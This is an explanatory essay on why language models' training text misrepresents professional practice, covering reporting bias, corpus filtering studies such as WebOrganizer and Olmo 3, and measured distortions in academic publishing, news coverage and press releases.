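# Gaps between public text and practitioner knowledge in what language models learn

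## Why writing about the world differs from the world

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People now ask models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models questions that they would once have taken to a doctor, an engineer or a financial adviser. These programs rely mostly on what people have written about such work, since they have never examined a patient or lost their own money on a trade. But people do not write about things in proportion to how often those things happen.

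Most of this writing is *public text*, meaning web pages, papers, news, books and open code that anyone can read and a crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages) can collect. *Practitioner knowledge* is what people know from doing a job, whether they write it down privately, mention it to a colleague or never put it into words. The two overlap a good deal, but where they differ, a model may give advice that fits what is written about a trade better than how people practise it.

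### From text to beliefs

Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, developers assemble an enormous body of text, the *pretraining corpus*, and the program works through it predicting the next word. For each stretch of text it assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, of which there are billions, so that the word which did follow would have had a higher probability. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words; OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives more than ten trillion of them as the size of that model's text.)

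A language model acquires facts, and beliefs about how common things are, as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the model's probabilities approach the relative frequencies in the training text over the course of training. If "success" follows some opening phrase three times as often as "failure" does, a well-trained model will put the odds at about three to one. Those odds describe wording in the training text, but they can easily shape the model's answer when someone asks how projects usually go. The *world model* of a language model, in the sense that matters for advice, is the set of beliefs about facts, frequencies and causes that its answers imply.

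*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) contrasts weather models, which start from measurements of the natural environment, with language models, which start from text that already represents something else. It concludes that a language model is a model of its text and not of the world. This slightly overstates the difference, because text carries a great deal of information about the world, and a program has to capture much of it to predict text well. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) found in *Event knowledge in large language models* that even older models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher, though they were less consistent at telling likely events from merely possible ones. The 2025 paper's conclusion is still right about where the errors will lie, since training a program only to predict slanted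 text does not push it to remove the slant.

In *post-training*, the next stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on feedback. People or other programs rate the model's answers, and the training makes the better-rated sort more likely. This stage turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It also brings in some practitioner knowledge. OpenAI, for example, had experienced professionals help create data that represents real knowledge work. The rest of the training data isn't purely public either. The same summary lists private datasets and, subject to opt-outs, conversations with users, and it allows for partners' unpublished archives. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, lists licensed datasets and physical texts that the company acquired. Neither summary gives the share of data that comes from each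 source.

### Three gaps

Writing can differ from practice because people write about something too much or too little, write about it misleadingly, or don't write about it at all. A remedy for one of these problems is often useless against another.

Crashes are the standard example of events that people write about too much or too little relative to how often they happen. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* compared US accident statistics with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. In 2006 the country had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged a plane as a crash. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times. Per mile, motorcycles were several hundred times more likely to crash than planes, but their crashes got fewer than half as many mentions. Gordon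 and Van Durme called this kind of difference between how often something happens and how often people write about it *reporting bias*.

This distortion is common. In the same text, "was late" appears about fifteen times as often as "was on time", and murdering is mentioned far more often than breathing. "Won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Sometimes the distortion comes from what happens to have an encyclopedia entry. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extracted the colours of things from Wikipedia for *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, and the top colour for a penguin was blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin.

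Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits of communication. The first is following a rule described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should be as informative as they need to be and no more. People don't usually mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow, because the listener would assume it. The second is writing about what interests them or matters to them, so a report of a forest fire counts the houses but leaves out the chipmunks. These habits are sensible among people who share a background, but they cause problems when the reader is a program that lacks it. The first habit is common in professional writing. An experienced engineer writing for other engineers describes the unusual fault and leaves out the routine checks, because they all do them.

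Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, was an early example of this problem. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, the only people it had records of from before 1900 were famous, so it once concluded that everybody born before then was famous. Cyc may have reached this false conclusion from records that were all true.

Misleading writing is a different problem, because its individual statements are wrong or out of date. Rumours are a common example. Many web pages have asserted that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, but their number is no evidence that he was. Repetition is a poor guide even on plainer matters. Knext, a program that extracted general claims from text, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse. The correct claim was more common, but the margin was small enough to cast doubt on counting as a way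 to settle what is true. When people rated a sample of Knext's claims, they found claims that appeared only once less acceptable than those that appeared more often. Repetition beyond twice brought almost no further improvement.

Other knowledge never reaches public text. Some of it is *proprietary knowledge*, which people write down but keep private because secrecy is profitable or the law requires it, such as a trading firm's methods or a hospital's records. Some is shared only in private, like the advice a foreman gives an apprentice over lunch. Some is *tacit knowledge*, which its holders cannot or do not put into words.

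The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who illustrated it with riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep his balance with no idea, or quite a wrong idea, of how he does it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to the whole performance, and we rely on the many small movements that compose it without attending to them. A cyclist who turned his full attention to the movements would spoil the ride. Recognising a face works in the same way. Any description of a friend also fits millions of strangers, yet we could pick the friend out from among them at a glance.

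Polanyi extends the point to professions. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside, and doctors keep acquiring diagnostic skill that "they could not learn from books". He argues that people can teach these skills without being able to state them fully, because instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil closes by his own effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell him.

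Polanyi's later and better-known formula, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". Someone may still find a way to tell it. Polanyi allows that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and something similar may be possible with language models. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) showed a model how expert tutors replied to pupils' mistakes in arithmetic. The guidance it drew from those replies helped novices more than the experts' own stated method did. But the model had to see the experts at work, which public text seldom shows.

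### The selection model

An event leaves a trace in the corpus only if somebody writes it down, somebody publishes the writing, somebody collects it for training, and the developer then keeps it. Any of these steps can favour one outcome over another, so the corpus can cover some events too much and others too little. A team may write up a project that worked and move on quickly from one that failed. An employer may publish a flattering report and keep an unflattering one internal. The crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic stop at paywalls and passwords, so text behind them has to come in by another route, such as a licence. A *quality filter*, a program that scores documents to select which ones enter the corpus, may rate a polished page above a mechanic's rough note.

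Multiply the chances of passing each step, given that the event has passed the steps before it, and the product is the chance that the event reaches the corpus. The *reporting ratio* is this chance for one outcome divided by the same chance for its alternative; it measures how many times likelier the one is to get into writing and stay there. Bayes' rule then gives

odds in text = true odds × reporting ratio.

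In an invented example, 30% of projects in some trade succeed. People write up 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures, and everything they write passes the later steps. Out of every 100 projects, 18 are successes with a write-up (0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18) and 7 are failures with one (0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07). The corpus therefore describes 25 projects, and 72% of them are successes (0.18 / 0.25). The formula gives the same answer. The true odds of success are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43 to 1. Multiplying them by the reporting ratio of 6 gives odds in the text of about 2.57 to 1, which is 72%. Every write-up is accurate, but someone who read them all would still think that most projects in the trade succeed.

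More text from people with the same habits does not help. Ten times as many write-ups would still show 72%, but the figure would look more authoritative. Modest preferences also compound. If people are twice as likely to report a success as a failure, and three times as likely to make a report of success public as a report of failure, then a success is six times as likely as a failure to appear in public text, even though no single person has been very selective.

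If we knew the reporting ratio, we could divide by it and recover the true 30%, but we cannot learn the ratio from the text alone. A corpus in which 72% of projects succeed could come from a trade where 72% really do and people report successes and failures at the same rate, from one where 30% do and the ratio is 6, or from one where 10% do and the ratio is about 23. Telling these apart takes *ground truth*, a measurement that does not depend on what people published, such as a complete register of projects started before the results were in. If nobody ever writes up a failure, failures are absent from the text rather than underreported, and there is no finite ratio to divide by.

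Misleading accounts make this worse. If half of the failures in the write-ups are reported as successes, the apparent success rate rises from 72% to 86% (0.215 / 0.25), and dividing by 6 no longer gives the true figure.

In real corpora, a single event may produce thousands of documents, so the arithmetic should use mentions per event instead of the chance of any mention. Gordon and Van Durme's figures come to roughly 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash, a reporting ratio of about 2,700. This ratio is only an illustration, because the crashes are from one country in one year, while the web text also covers other places, other years and presumably many films. Still, better-matched data would be unlikely to close a gap that large.

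### What this means for advice

A client can ask a human adviser how many similar jobs they have done, but that question has no useful counterpart for a language model. A model may write fluently about a procedure because its training data included notes by people who carry it out, or because the data included many articles based on other articles, and the prose may be much the same either way. In the invented trade above, a client who consulted a model trained only on the published record would get a clear, well-written answer that such projects usually succeed.

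A model's willingness to answer is no better a sign of accuracy than its fluency. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same, so users had no more reason to believe its answers.

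A model's beliefs may still differ from the slant of its corpus, because public text also contains accident statistics, audits and papers about what other papers leave out. Ordinary sentences also imply things they don't state. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and Gordon and Van Durme proposed mining such constructions for knowledge that people rarely state outright. A capable model may combine this evidence and give an answer closer to the truth than the raw count of sentences would suggest. Whether models do so has to be tested by experiment, and *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) examined this question in earlier models.

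Anyone judging a model's answer in a professional field can start by finding out what the model was trained on, as far as the developer's disclosures allow. They can then ask how academic papers, news and promotional writing misstate the field's practice, and whether the model repeats those misstatements or corrects for them. To check, they can test the model on facts where the public record is wrong and the correct answer is known. Finance, medicine and engineering will need different tests because the public record in each leaves out different things. Before deciding how much weight to give the answer, they can also see whether anyone can supply the model with the knowledge that was never published.

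## Finding out what text a model was trained on

A developer can have a copy of a corpus and still have little idea what is in it. Most of the text in open training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of unlabeled web pages. Counting words is an old way to get a first impression. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, looked for words that seemed common only because some pages repeated them many times. In ukWac, a crawl of British websites, these included "insurance", "mortgage" and "nigritude", the last because of a 2004 contest to get a page about a nonsense phrase to the top of Google's results. He also used a program to group words that tend to occur together into topics. OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, had a lot of US political news, while ukWac had more about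 education, government services and things for sale.

### Labelling pages by topic and format

A list of topics does not distinguish a clinical trial report from a hospital's press release about the trial. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that labels every web page with one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, which describe the page's style, purpose and origin.

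The team drafted the categories by hand, starting from existing web directories. They then had Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after reviewing its choices. Running that model over a whole corpus would have cost far too much, so they trained small classifiers, with 140 million parameters instead of 405 billion, to reproduce its labels. They trained each classifier first on a million labels from a cheaper model, then on 80,000 from the large one. The team applied the classifiers to 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, from which simple rules had already removed junk and duplicates.

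On pages that the large model labeled with at least 75% confidence, the small classifiers agreed with it 93.5% of the time on topic and 91.8% on format. These figures measure agreement with another program, not a human expert, and the large model changed 2 or 3% of those labels when the options were listed in a different order. The labels are good enough to show that a corpus has four times as many product pages as academic papers, but a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point means little.

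The categories are also broad. "Finance & Business" includes marketing, human resources and credit cards, and "Health" includes wellness and veterinary science. "Industrial" covers mining, farming, manufacturing, utilities and construction, while engineering is under science and technology. A large share for "Finance & Business" is therefore not evidence that the corpus contains much writing by professional traders.

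### What quality filters keep

Wettig and colleagues used the labels to examine two well-known quality filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model that predicts how a larger model would rate a page's educational value. The DCLM-fasttext filter uses words and word pairs to score how closely text resembles a reference collection, which is mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. The team kept the 30 billion tokens that each filter scored highest, out of 200 billion. The table shows shares of the text, in per cent, before and after filtering. These shares may differ in the larger datasets that other teams released under the filters' names.

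| | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formats** | | | |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Organisations' news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| **Topics** | | | |
| Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Industrial | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

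FineWeb-Edu more than tripled the share of academic writing and cut that of product pages by almost two thirds. Only 15% of all the text survived, including about 54% of the academic writing and about 5% of the text on product pages, so even academic writing shrank in absolute terms. In the selection model, this step alone favours academic writing over product pages by ten to one. DCLM-fasttext discarded about 97% of organisations' news but raised the shares of blogs and comment sections, presumably because its reference collection is conversational.

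The shares of professional topics changed just as much. Finance had a slightly larger share than health before filtering, but after the FineWeb-Edu filter, health had nearly four times the share of finance. The share of industrial topics rose under one filter and fell by half under the other.

A complaint that models have read too many papers, or too much marketing, therefore means little unless it refers to a specific stage. Product pages and organisations' own news make up about 15% of the cleaned crawl but under 4% of what DCLM-fasttext keeps. Promotion can still get in under other labels, since a post that a company paid for can be labelled as a blog post.

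A filter can change how often a trade appears to succeed, even if it doesn't select for success. Suppose people in a trade describe their successes in papers and their failures on personal blogs, and the crawl contains twice as much text about success as about failure. FineWeb-Edu multiplies the share of academic writing by 3.6 and that of blogs by 0.7, so the ratio of success to failure in the text would rise from 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1. With DCLM-fasttext, it would be a little over 3 to 1. Real trades don't split their successes and failures so neatly between papers and blogs, and a filter might not affect papers about one trade as it affects academic writing in general.

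Developers use these filters because they raise test scores. When Wettig and colleagues trained small models on each selection, the average score on nine standard tests rose from 51.6% without a filter to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM-fasttext. Much of FineWeb-Edu's gain came from the kinds of page it keeps. Randomly chosen pages that matched each filter's mix of topics and formats gave 84% of the improvement for FineWeb-Edu and 35% for DCLM-fasttext.

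The best text to train on also depends on the test. The team used hundreds of tiny models to predict the best mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and got 16.8% academic writing and almost no user reviews. The predicted mixture for HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, had 1.9% academic writing and 20.2% tutorials. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection was also noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web pages than the one trained on unfiltered text.

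### A complete recipe: Olmo 3

Few developers publish a full list of their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 models in December 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and the mixture of 5.9 trillion drawn from it for pretraining. Web pages make up 87% of the pool but 76.1% of the mixture. Science PDFs rise from 10.4% to 13.6%, and code from 1.5% to 6.9%, which required repeating the code about three times. Most of the rest is mathematics. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

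The web pages had already been heavily filtered before they reached the pool. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed about 40% for being too short or too long, then filtered out spam, pages full of symbols or repetition, and text in other languages. That left about 39 billion documents, three quarters of which were copies or near-copies of others. In the end, 3.15 billion documents contributed to the mixture.

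Removing copies from a corpus removes one source of reporting bias, because a press release that hundreds of sites printed word for word then counts only once. If each site rewrote the story in its own words, the versions are too different for the deduplication program to match, so all of them stay.

The team then put some repetition back. A classifier scored each page by its resemblance to chatbot conversations and plain-language answers from Reddit. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The training data may therefore include several copies of a page that reads like a helpful reply and omit a technician's terse notes on the same fault.

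The team also had to decide how much of each topic to include. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain the method. They train many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measure each one's error on 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and common-sense questions. (The error is, in effect, how improbable the model found the right answer.) For each task *i* they then fit the formula

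predicted error = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *A*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + …),

where *p*₁ is the share of the first topic in the mixture, *p*₂ the share of the second and so on. Each *A* measures how strongly a topic affects the error on that task, and *c*ᵢ is the part of the error that no mixture removes. A solver then searches for the shares with the lowest average predicted error, with a limit on how often any topic may repeat and a penalty for straying too far from the natural proportions.

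For Olmo 3, this procedure greatly increased the shares of science, mathematics and software development. A topic's share depends on how much it improves scores on the chosen tasks, regardless of how many people work in that field. If no task depends on knowing how builders price a job, the procedure does not favor pages about it. The topic labels are also less accurate than in the original WebOrganizer, because the team used a faster classifier that matched the reference labels about 76% of the time.

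Such a model also learns from text after pretraining. Olmo 3 next went through a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen particular abilities. By the team's labels, more than half of that text is synthetic, such as worked mathematics problems and questions and answers that programs wrote from Reddit posts. The mix of text in this stage therefore differs from that in pretraining, although the stage is less than a fiftieth of the size.

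### Which PDFs get in

The PDFs are worth examining closely for professional questions because so many reports, manuals and datasheets are PDFs. The Olmo 3 crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and gathered 238 million PDFs. Filtering them by language, spam and readability, then removing near-copies, reduced these to 156 million.

Ettinger and colleagues next filtered for personal data. Their test was "is this document type intended for public dissemination?", because a simple search for names and employers would flag conference papers as well as bank statements. One model checked the first page of each file for sensitive details, and a second used the first 5,000 characters to classify the document. Rules based on the two results removed 4.9% of the files and left 148 million. A last round removed files that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, along with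 some in other languages that the earlier check had missed, leaving 108 million.

The privacy rule is sensible, but many of the documents in which professionals record their work are about identifiable people and were never meant to circulate. A discharge letter, a loan application or an accident report that names the injured worker could all fail the test if they had been posted on a public website. Published case reports and articles about lending pass, since they were written for the public.

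The limits on tables and numbers could remove a different set of working documents, such as test certificates, maintenance logs, bills of materials and lists of a fund's holdings. They could also remove evidence that would correct a slanted picture, such as accident statistics, which are mostly tables. A report that discusses the figures would pass, but an appendix that lists them might not. The loss is probably smaller for ordinary web pages. Tables, glossaries and similar data made up 2.1% of the text that Wettig and colleagues labelled, and FineWeb-Edu slightly raised their share.

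### Whose websites survive

Formats and topics reveal little about who wrote the text. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with a page describing the person or organisation behind them. They randomly chose one other page from each site and ran ten filters for quality or English on it, of kinds that developers had used for earlier models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA.

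They compared the filters in two cases, one where a developer keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and one where a developer removes only the bottom 10%. A filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would keep or remove about 10% of each occupation's pages. When keeping the top 10%, their copy of the GPT-3 filter, which favours text like Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites. When removing the bottom 10%, it removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from estate agents'. It also removed more than 10% of pages from sites about house cleaning, insurance and care.

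A home inspector's website is mostly advertising, so on average the filter may lose little of value. But it applies the same bias to the rare page where he explains what a damp patch behind a boiler usually means. Using trade vocabulary doesn't help him either. In occupations that a filter already scored highly, pages with more specialist vocabulary scored even higher, but in the lowest-scoring occupations, Lucy and colleagues found that such vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score further.

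Pages from less prestigious occupations also scored lower on quality, though the link was small. Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', even on the same topic, and a country's wealth had no significant relation to its scores, so money and institutional backing do not explain the pattern well.

The language checks matter for manufacturing text. In the collection, 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a group whose typical words were "quality" and "equipment", and 18% of that group scored in the bottom 10% on one common English check. Such pages often consist of product names and specifications, which the checks can misclassify as another language. Some are also partly in Chinese or another local language.

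The results also differed between filters. Insurance and care sites did badly under the GPT-3 filter but better than most under one set of hand-written rules on length, repetition and common words. These filters are several years old, and developers may now use quite different ones. The results show that a filter can remove an occupation's writing without anyone intending it, but they don't show which occupations' writing is missing from a 2026 model's training data.

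### What crawlers cannot reach

Filters act only on text that a crawler has collected. Olmo 3's crawler, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, stops at paywalls. It also obeys robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a site to avoid. Sharoff attributed the large share of education and government text in ukWac partly to those sites blocking crawlers less often. Publishers who sell trade journals, technical standards or market data have more reason to keep crawlers out, and practitioners pay for that material because it is useful to them.

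Some pages in the corpus stop at a paywall or a login. WebOrganizer groups these with other incomplete pages in a format called "Truncated", which accounts for 0.9% of the cleaned web text. This figure doesn't measure how much text is behind paywalls, because the label also covers video descriptions and a two-sentence preview may stand for a two-hundred-page report.

The 4.9% of PDFs that failed the privacy test is also a poor measure of how much private text exists. It counts only documents that had ended up on the public web, mostly near academic sites. The crawler could not reach hospital records and company files that had stayed private. Researchers cannot tell from a corpus alone how much text it is missing or what its reporting ratio is.

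A total for private writing would be of limited use, since much of it is small talk. For a particular question, it is better to ask which document would settle it and whether documents of that kind are ever public. A listed company's annual accounts usually are, but a trading desk's complete order log is not. Unless a developer has bought such logs, a model can learn about them only from what people chose to say afterwards.

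### Models with no published mixture

The companies that make the most capable models describe their training data only in outline, so anyone judging those models has to rely on indirect evidence.

Open corpora are the best guide to the public part of a commercial model's training text. Wettig and colleagues describe leading models as relying overwhelmingly on crawled web text, and Ettinger and colleagues built their mixture largely from the same types of source as other open recipes. Commercial companies face the same spam and duplicates on the web and compete on similar tests, so it is a fair guess that they too cut product pages and add extra science and code. Meta's paper on Llama 3 confirms a little of this. As Wettig and colleagues note, it briefly mentions a classifier that reduces "over-represented" kinds of text.

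A guess about what text a model was trained on is less reliable for text that a company can license, buy or generate. Two laboratories could start from the same crawl, but one could hold far more medical journals than the other.

A model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it uses, is another clue to its training text. Before training, a program builds the list by merging the pairs of characters or word pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, so the list roughly reflects that sample. Sharoff found "pomeranian", "montane", "italianate" and "prelate" in the vocabulary of BERT, a Google model from 2018. These words are common in some Wikipedia articles but rare in most other writing, and Wikipedia was one of BERT's main sources.

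In 2024, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues turned this idea into a method that Wettig and colleagues cite as a way to recover the mixture of a private corpus. It uses the order of the merges to infer the proportions of each kind of text. Because it needs the merge list and samples of each kind of text for comparison, it is better suited to telling code from prose, or French from English, than surgeons' notes from articles about surgery. It also estimates the mixture of the text used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the mixture used to train the model.

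## How academic, news and promotional writing misstate practice

Knowing that a tenth of a corpus is academic writing helps only if we also know which way academic writing tends to be wrong. Researchers have measured the direction of error for several kinds of text by comparing them with a fuller record, such as a regulator's files or a national count of deaths. Most of the good measurements come from medicine, where such records are unusually complete.

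### Academic writing

A study that finds an effect is easier to publish than one that finds nothing, and researchers need publications. The resulting reporting bias is called *publication bias*. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called it the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals are filled with the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit unpublished in file drawers.

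Measuring the bias requires finding the unpublished trials. This is possible for antidepressants because drug companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved. The agency also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so a company can't hide a trial or change what it was meant to measure. Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews as ground truth in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They searched the journals for each of 74 trials, which covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

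The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that Turner's team judged to convey a positive result, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, but by the FDA's judgment 51% were.

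Missing trials explain only about half of that error. Positive trials were 2.5 times as likely to be published as the others (97% versus 39%). If the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, 73% would have looked positive. The 11 relabelled trials raised that share to 94%.

The bias also made the drugs look stronger. Effect size here is the difference in average improvement between drug and placebo patients, divided by the spread of individual results. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so the journals overstated a real effect. The study could not show whether companies and authors had held papers back or editors had rejected them.

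Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, and journals reported all 15 of those accurately. Of the 15 negative trials, journals reported 7 as negative and did not publish 6. The other 2 appeared only in a joint paper, which reached a positive result by pooling them and using a different method of handling patients who dropped out. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. Of the trials in the journals, 71% appeared positive, compared with 50% of all the trials, a much smaller gap than before. The inflation of effect size had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, and for the two newest drugs the journals matched the FDA's files.

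Four drugs are a small sample, and the remaining inflation disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Still, registration rules could plausibly explain the improvement. In 2004 an international committee of medical editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that had been registered in advance, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think that such rules played a major part, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own. Reported benefits therefore probably need a larger downward correction for a drug from the 1990s than for one from the 2010s.

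A published negative result can still read like a positive one. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* examined 66 reports of allergy and immunology trials whose outcomes were not statistically significant, and found spin in the title or abstract of 35. Abstracts are usually free to read even when the full paper is paywalled, so a crawler may collect the spin without the results section that would correct it. Abstracts have also become more promotional. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites a study of about 2.4 million abstracts from research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which the use of 139 hype adjectives grew significantly between 1985 and 2020.

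### News

News outlets depend on attention, and readers click on stories that are new, dramatic and about a particular person. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, measured this effect in *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) by comparing US deaths in 2023 with that year's articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website.

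They chose the 12 leading causes of death and added homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Together these accounted for 76% of all deaths. They searched for articles that used words related to a cause more than once, which excluded most obituaries and passing mentions. The table gives some of the *New York Times* results, with shares from Our World in Data's *Media Deaths Analysis*. The last column is each cause's share of coverage divided by its share of deaths.

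| Cause | Share of deaths (%) | Share of coverage (%) | Coverage relative to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5 | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| Cancer | 26.6 | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Stroke | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Drug overdose | 1.8 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Homicide | 0.97 | 41.9 | 43 |

Dividing one figure in the last column by another gives the reporting ratio of two causes. Against heart disease, the ratio is about 450 for homicide and about 13 for accidents. Our World in Data counted 436 articles for 680,981 deaths from heart disease, or about one for every 1,600 deaths, compared with about one for every three or four deaths from homicide.

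These ratios are rough. The search terms for homicide include "assault" and "shooting", so some of the articles are about crimes in which nobody died (Acisu, 2025, methodology for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*). But the pattern does not depend on one newspaper, since the ratio of homicide to heart disease is still about 380 across more than 200 US outlets.

The figure for terrorism is much less reliable. Our World in Data reports that terrorism's share of coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, but that calculation uses a share of deaths rounded to 0.001%. The actual count, 16 deaths out of about 2.3 million, gives a ratio closer to 26,000. Neither ratio means much, because the coverage includes terrorism in foreign conflicts, while the deaths are all American.

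The three outlets differ in their politics but had a similar mix of coverage. News sources all compete for the same kind of attention, so their agreement is weak evidence that something is common. In a professional field, the same incentive should produce many stories about collapsed bridges and bankrupt funds, and few about inspections that found no problems.

### Press releases and marketing

Organisations issue press releases to get attention for themselves. *A scientometric-inspired framework to analyze EurekAlert! press releases* (2023) analysed 455,703 that appeared on a single science news website between 1996 and 2021. The releases are free to read and written in plain language.

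In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 related national news stories. Coders rated how strongly each text gave advice, claimed that one thing caused another, or applied findings from animals or cells to humans. On the causal scale, for example, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

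Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the results of both studies, in per cent. "News after exaggeration" is the share of stories that exaggerated when the release had done so, and "news otherwise" is the share that exaggerated when the release had not.

| | Exaggerated releases | News after exaggeration | News otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
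| **2011** | | | |
| Advice | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Causal claims | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Animals to humans | 36 | 86 | 10 |
| **2014–15** | | | |
| Advice | 51 | 49 | 60 |
| Causal claims | 27 | 82 | 16 |
| Animals to humans | 21 | 72 | 9 |

The link between press releases and news stories held up for causal claims and animal research but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist sensibly added that readers should not overindulge, coders had to count that advice as exaggerated.

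These comparisons cannot prove that releases cause exaggerated news, since a journalist and a press officer might both read too much into the same paper. To test this, Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 releases from nine British press offices (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). For a randomly chosen group of releases, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases in that group and 52% in the rest, a small but statistically significant difference. The trial probably understates the effect, because the offices could refuse the suggestions and many of the other releases were already well worded. When the team instead grouped releases by whether their wording matched the evidence, the figures were 60% and 32%, but that comparison was not randomised.

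Exaggeration may not increase news coverage. Careful wording did not reduce coverage in the trial, where 55% of releases made the news in both groups. Sumner and colleagues and Bratton and colleagues also found no clear gain from exaggerating, although a Dutch study cited by Bratton and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to be picked up. Public text will still contain exaggeration if press officers believe it works.

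Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that press releases overstated causal claims less often after Sumner's study attracted attention. They looked only at papers that had not overstated causal claims themselves. Releases for these papers did so in 28% of cases in early 2014 and 13% in early 2015, just after the attention to Sumner's study. The rate in 2011 was 19% on a similar measure, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

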